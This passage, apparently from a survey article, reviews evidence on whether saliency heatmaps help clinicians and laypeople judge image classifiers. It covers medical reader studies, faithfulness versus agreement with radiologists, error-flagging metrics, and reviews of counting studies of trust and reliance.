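In another version of the abstract, which reports nine readers and 1,804 images, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) describe where heatmaps helped. For patients with the disease, doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with both grades and heatmaps. The model alone was correct 57.5% of the time. The extra benefit from heatmaps appeared when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, and when advanced disease had signs that doctors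 often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. In those cases a heatmap could point to something the doctor might otherwise have overlooked, without requiring the doctor to judge the model.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether saliency maps protect clinicians from a faulty model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The study randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions with or without explanations. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not.

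Predictions from a standard model improved diagnoses, while those from a deliberately biased model made them worse. According to JAMA's summary of the study, the image-based explanations did not reduce this harm. The University of Michigan reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density for a model biased against patients over 80. The fault was therefore visible to participants with medical training, but they still did not recover from the bad advice. This is stronger evidence against maps as a safeguard than the results on dogs, where people often lacked the knowledge to judge the highlighted features.

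### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Some newer studies report large benefits from heatmaps, but their designs often don't separate the effect of the map from other effects. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. A second reading is likely to be faster, and may be more accurate, even without a map. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) used the same order with six intensive-care doctors, who recorded a diagnosis and then looked at the same X-ray with a heatmap. Having half of the readers look twice without a map would have separated the two effects.

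Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, came closer to isolating the effect of the saliency map. The 94 participants, 54 of them students, looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They answered first without help, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and later with the AI's diagnosis. Their answers can therefore be compared before and after they saw the heatmap alone, but again no comparison group looked at the X-rays twice without help.

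The AI in that study had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or, among students, when an abnormality was present. Participants' trust fell during the study, so the heatmaps and diagnoses gave them some sense that the AI was unreliable but did not protect them from its errors. Each participant saw only three examinations, so they had very little experience from which to learn when to doubt the AI.

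False markings can mislead people, as *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless spot as an aneurysm, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Because the marking was also the AI's prediction, it is unclear whether readers followed the location or the claim that an aneurysm was there.

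In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) again used dog breeds, and showed participants Grad-CAM maps either alone or with a written explanation from GPT-4o, a language model. The written explanations made participants more confident and more likely to accept wrong predictions, but not more accurate overall. This is consistent with Kayser and colleagues' study, in which people relied too much on written explanations. Everyone in Naiseh and colleagues' study saw a map, so the study does not show whether people would have done better without one.

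Doctors' opinions of heatmaps are mixed at best. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, participants rated heatmaps at 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, below both a plain box around the suspicious area (3.67) and no explanation (3.24). They also thought heatmaps would speed up their work less than no explanation would.

### Agreement with radiologists is not faithfulness

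Medical researchers often check maps by comparing them with regions that specialists have marked. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven attribution methods this way on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays so that the maps could be compared with human performance. For each finding, the researchers measured the overlap with the reference outline and whether the map's brightest point fell inside it.

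Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven saliency methods. In the July 2022 version of the paper, its overlap with the reference was still 26.6% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, though Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists did on two findings. The journal version, also called *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), links the largest gaps to findings that are small or have complex shapes, which is consistent with the limited resolution of Grad-CAM's grid.

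A saliency map can score poorly for different reasons. The classifier detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues point out that the classifier may be using the wrong part of the image and the map may show this correctly, or the classifier may be using the right part and the map may be wrong, or both may be at fault. In the first case, the map should make a doctor distrust the classifier, but in the second it would make them reject a good one. Comparing the maps with outlines cannot distinguish these cases.

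A map can also score well while hiding a classifier's fault, as with the snow classifier. Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs by looking for the tube that doctors insert to treat them, and so misses untreated patients. A map that highlights the lung would score better than a faithful map that highlights the tube.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) therefore tests agreement and faithfulness separately. It compares maps with radiologists' markings and with control boxes placed elsewhere, then hides image patches one at a time to see whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Every medical vision-language model in the study failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all. The paper calls a heatmap faithful only if it agrees with the radiologists' markings and highlights patches that affect the output. This definition is too strict, because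 it would make the accurate map of the tube unfaithful.

Doctors who see a poor map may distrust the model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that the highlights for a muscle disease were "very broad and generic" or in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it, though the maps alone could not show whether this distrust was justified.

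### Plausible maps beside wrong diagnoses

Doctors could still benefit from saliency maps of uncertain faithfulness if the maps looked more plausible for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 chest X-ray heatmaps at an average of 4.39 out of 5, but all 100 came from correct predictions, and heatmaps for wrong predictions might have scored just as well.

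Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, studied the mistakes of three networks using 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps. The images came from VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Vietnam on which several radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. When a network named the wrong disease, its map still tended to highlight a real abnormality, significantly more than the researchers' chance baseline predicted. For one network, Swin-B, 51.4% of missed findings were "attentive" misses, in which the network failed to report a finding that its map highlighted. All of Swin-B's missed cases of enlarged heart were attentive misses, perhaps partly because most maps would highlight some part of an enlarged heart anyway.

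These maps may still be faithful. A network can respond to a real shadow in the lung and mislabel it, just as ResNet-50 could respond to a fox's ears and predict the wrong kind of fox. In a randomisation test, DenseNet-121's maps stayed too similar after its weights were randomised (a correlation of 0.512), so some of its highlights may reflect little of what it had learned. Swin-B clearly passed the test, so its attentive misses are harder to dismiss as a fault of the maps. Even for correct predictions, no network's maps placed more than 15.3% of their total score inside the radiologists' boxes.

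In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025), researchers told radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if its heatmap extended beyond the tumour's edge or was mostly blue, because they had seen such heatmaps for misclassified tumours. They then compared radiologists with and without the whole system, so the benefit of this advice alone is unknown.

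Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a similar rule without human readers. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on X-rays from one American hospital and also tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. For each map, they calculated

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the highlight inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

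A uniform map scores 1, and a map concentrated on the heart and lungs scores higher. If plausible maps accompanied correct diagnoses, a high $E$ would identify the network's correct findings. The researchers measured this by the probability that a correct finding has a higher $E$ than a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For DenseNet-121, $E$ scored 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi, while the network's confidence scored 0.646 and 0.685. Adding $E$ to a warning system based on confidence improved it by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals, and made it worse in Hanoi. The system had learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error because, after adjusting for confidence, reports with such maps were wrong slightly more often at the training hospital, but in Hanoi they were right more often. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that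 this reversal came largely from a different mix of diseases.

The poor result makes sense because DenseNet-121, like the networks rebuilt for class activation maps, gets its class score by adding up the evidence in the map's cells. It therefore raises a confident false alarm only when it finds strong evidence somewhere in the image. That evidence usually lay in the chest, as it did for correct reports. Zain and colleagues' maps, which marked real abnormalities under the wrong names, are consistent with this explanation.

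The measure is coarse because it reflects only whether a highlight falls in the chest. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's reported findings had maps that scored below 1, so there were few obviously misplaced highlights to catch. A radiologist might notice that a highlight lies on the wrong part of the lung, but the study did not test this. Still, the simple rule of selecting findings by $E$ did considerably worse than selecting them by the network's confidence. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest $E$ reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half in which the network was most confident reduced it to 42.1%.

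## What the user studies show when counted together

Experiments with saliency maps have produced conflicting results, partly because they gave people very different tasks. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, Romy Müller's 2024 review, looks for a pattern in 68 studies from 52 publications. Müller searched four databases in February 2024 and followed up citations. The review includes only studies that used maps computed by a real attribution method from a real neural network and that measured people's performance, such as their accuracy, speed or agreement with the AI. Müller left out studies that measured only trust or other self-reports, because people often rate explanations highly without performing any better with them. Müller set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical analysis.

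Laypeople took part in at least 61.8% of the studies, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Another 16.2% did not describe their participants, who were presumably laypeople too. Only six studies tested experts in the subject of the images, and four tested AI experts. Grad-CAM appeared in 57.4% of the studies, SmoothGrad in 20.6%, Integrated Gradients in 14.7% and LIME in 10.3%, and half of the studies used more than one method. About 69% used pictures that anyone can classify. The review therefore has the most evidence about crowd workers looking at everyday photographs, and much less about doctors.

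### Why the percentages exceed 100

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who saw maps with people who did not, or the same people with and without maps. Müller found a benefit in 26 of these studies (55.3%), a null effect in 33 (70.2%) and a cost in 14 (29.8%). The counts overlap because one study can report different results for different conditions or measures. Sayres and colleagues' heatmaps, for example, helped doctors grade diseased eyes but led to more errors on healthy ones. At least 12 of the 47 studies found both a benefit and a null effect.

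A study counts towards "benefit" whether maps raised accuracy by 1 point or by 20, and whether it tested 10 people or 1,000. For this reason, Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviews, go further and call it unacceptable to count studies by statistical significance. Suppose maps raised accuracy by 5 points in all 47 studies, but each study was so small that it had a 30% chance of a significant result. About 14 studies would report a benefit and 33 would report a null effect. More studies of the same size would make this misleading majority look more reliable.

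Counting can also exaggerate benefits. A study that makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one significant difference even if the maps have no effect. McKenzie and Brennan recommend counting only one outcome from each study, which would prevent a single chance result from adding a benefit to the total.

Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of how people performed, even counting those that just stated whether a difference was significant. So some of the benefits and null effects were probably never tested statistically. The totals are enough to conclude that saliency maps don't reliably help, but not to estimate how much they help on average.

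### What people had to do

Müller sorts the studies by what participants had to do. In 54.4% of them, participants judged the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or deciding whether to recommend it. In 39.7%, they classified the image themselves with the AI's help. The rest included both kinds of task.

The evidence that saliency maps help users is most consistent for detecting bias, such as a classifier's reliance on snow. Müller cites eight publications, but not all of them are independent confirmations. Colin and colleagues' experiments and a later paper by an overlapping team used similar tasks. Two others are by Adebayo and colleagues, who were more pessimistic about their results than Müller is, and two rely mainly on developers' accounts of their work. Still, experiments and interviews have different weaknesses, and both suggest that the maps help users detect bias.

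Colin and colleagues always asked participants to predict the model's answer, yet maps helped with wolves and leaves but not with foxes. The form of the task therefore does not explain when maps help. Colin and colleagues conclude, as does Müller, that a map helps when knowing where the model found its evidence is enough to solve the problem.

This explanation is plausible, but it needs testing on new experiments because Müller derived the categories from the same results they are meant to explain. In Baer and colleagues' later experiment with line graphs, accurate highlights helped people predict the AI's behavior, but most still could not name the pattern it used, which fits the explanation fairly well.

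Maps were much less useful when people classified images themselves. Müller found no convincing evidence that they help with everyday objects. Two studies reported benefits, but they compared maps with random guessing or with randomly chosen pieces of the image. With harder images, maps also generally failed to help laypeople tell similar birds or dog breeds apart, and doctors and sonar experts usually classified images no better with maps than without them.

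In two of the exceptions, maps served as feedback while people learned to distinguish similar categories, and accuracy improved in a later test. Experienced chess players also chose better moves with one kind of map, but worse moves with two other kinds. Müller had to exclude studies in which people searched an image for a target, because those studies did not separate the benefit of the map from that of the AI's advice. Older research outside explainable AI found that correct highlights help people find targets, so the review may have missed a use that suits maps well.

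### Help with wrong predictions or with right ones

Saliency maps helped people judge the AI mostly when its predictions were wrong, and helped them classify images mostly when its predictions were right. Müller considers this reasonable, since a map should expose the model's mistakes in the first task and point people to useful features in the second.

A less encouraging explanation is that maps make people generally doubt the AI more in the first kind of task, as may have happened in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and more inclined to agree with it in the second. Either change would help people on one kind of prediction and make no difference, or do harm, on the other, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

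Several results fit this account. In the studies where maps helped people judge the AI when it was wrong, they did not help, or did harm, when it was right. Five publications found that maps made people agree with an AI more often without making them more accurate. In one of these, by Cau and colleagues, maps increased agreement with the AI's low-confidence predictions and reduced agreement with its high-confidence ones. Calibrated trust would normally require the reverse. The pattern Müller found is therefore weak evidence that maps help people decide which predictions to believe.

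### Why the method seemed to matter so little

The choice of attribution method had less influence than Müller expected. It was the factor that studies most often reported as making a difference, but it was also the one they varied most often, and many of these comparisons included explanations other than saliency maps. The clearest differences between attribution methods appeared when people had to recognise an object from only the fragments a method had selected, which is not how people normally use a map. Even badly distorted maps usually reduced people's performance only slightly.

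Faithfulness can still matter. If a task does not depend on knowing where the evidence is, people will do equally well with an accurate map and a misleading one. When location did matter, the quality of the map sometimes made a large difference. In one bias-detection study, Grad-CAM maps helped people, while people given Integrated Gradients maps did no better than guessing. Müller also cites an experiment on visual quality control in which people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with none. The review excluded that experiment because its explanations were simulated.

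Some studies also defined a poor map as one that marks areas people consider irrelevant. This tests plausibility, so their results cannot show whether faithful maps are more useful than unfaithful ones.

Plain saliency maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. Many of these studies were designed to demonstrate the benefits of a new method, so the figure probably overstates the advantage of the alternatives. The most consistent improvement came from adding information about what the model had recognised in the highlighted area, for example by showing similar pictures. This supports Müller's view that showing the location alone is often not enough.

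### Counting studies of trust

Müller's review excluded studies that measured only trust, so it cannot show whether maps raise trust. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people, including explanations of recommendations, loan decisions and texts. Few of the papers concerned saliency maps for images. Of the surveyed papers that compared explanations with no explanation or a random one, about half found that explanations raised trust, and the other half could not confirm this. The survey lists eight papers for one result and six for the other.

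One paper shows that such a count depends on how trust is measured. Explaining medical suggestions made people follow them more but did not significantly raise the trust they reported. Rong and colleagues list the paper as positive in their text and as mixed in their table. They note that what people say and what they do are often only weakly correlated, and recommend measuring both.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), with marked differences between studies. That correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. It doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who like a system may rate both its explanations and its reliability more highly. Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with surveys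 and questionnaires, and the estimate is not specific to images. As in Rong and colleagues' count, extra trust in a bad model would count as a positive result.

### One decision with three names

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "trust" to mean different things. Raees and Papangelis separate perceived trust, which is what people believe about a system, from demonstrated trust, which is how they act towards it. Their third term, actual trust, also includes why people trust the system and is harder to measure. Their review covers 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

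Even these studies use three different definitions. Ten take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view and compare the final decision with the AI's advice. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view and include only cases where the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. The other two take the "dominance" view and assess whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. The table shows how each view classifies the same behaviour.

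| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

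These differences can change a study's conclusion. Suppose the snow classifier mislabels 20 photographs. Before seeing the labels, the ranger makes the same mistakes on 10 of them and keeps those answers afterwards, but correctly rejects the other 10 labels. On the traditional view, the ranger over-relied on the classifier in half the cases, but on the appropriateness view the ranger never did, because the classifier did not cause the 10 mistakes. The appropriateness view isolates the effect of the advice better, but only if the experiment records people's answers before they see the advice.

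The studies also used different measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Agreement and switching can both rise when people follow bad advice.

Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on input features, a category that includes saliency maps, among the aids that had no effect on appropriate reliance. They cite only two studies for this, and 20 of their 22 studies tested people without relevant expertise, so this is weak evidence about saliency maps in particular. Techniques that made people think harder before accepting advice did better.

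### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that researchers should stop assuming that explanations calibrate users' trust. They cite an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not weigh its content. When the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Afroogh and colleagues connect this with decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it errs. They also cite a study in which fluent written explanations from GPT-4 encouraged people to defer to bad recommendations about brain scans. In their view, calibrating trust requires safeguards that make users check the advice, such as asking them why it might be wrong.

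They add a more general argument about explanations that use a second, simpler model. If the second model represents the original completely and faithfully, the original was not a black box and needed no such explanation. Otherwise, a third model is needed to explain how the two are related, and so on without end. This argument is less convincing, because a partial explanation can be true without a further model to explain it. It also does not apply to gradient maps, which do not use a second model.

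Most of Müller's positive findings concern detecting faults in a model, so they conflict with the claim about trust less than they seem to. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations help developers debug, but criticize explanations meant to guide users' trust. Müller's results for people classifying images support this criticism, as does the finding that maps can increase agreement with wrong predictions.

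However, the division between developers and users is too simple. Crowd workers learned from Colin and colleagues' maps that a classifier relied on the background. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, which had no control group, far fewer students trusted a bad classifier after seeing explanations, and more of them mentioned the snow. This suggests that the students responded to what the explanations showed, not just to their presence. Explanations can therefore lower trust in a model that deserves less of it, at least when people can see the fault and know why it is a fault.

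That still falls well short of calibrating trust in each prediction. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify and certify AI systems before others rely on them, much as doctors prescribed acetaminophen safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Saliency maps would still have a use under this proposal, because the experts would have to look for shortcuts that ordinary accuracy tests miss, and Müller found that the evidence that maps help is most consistent for detecting bias.
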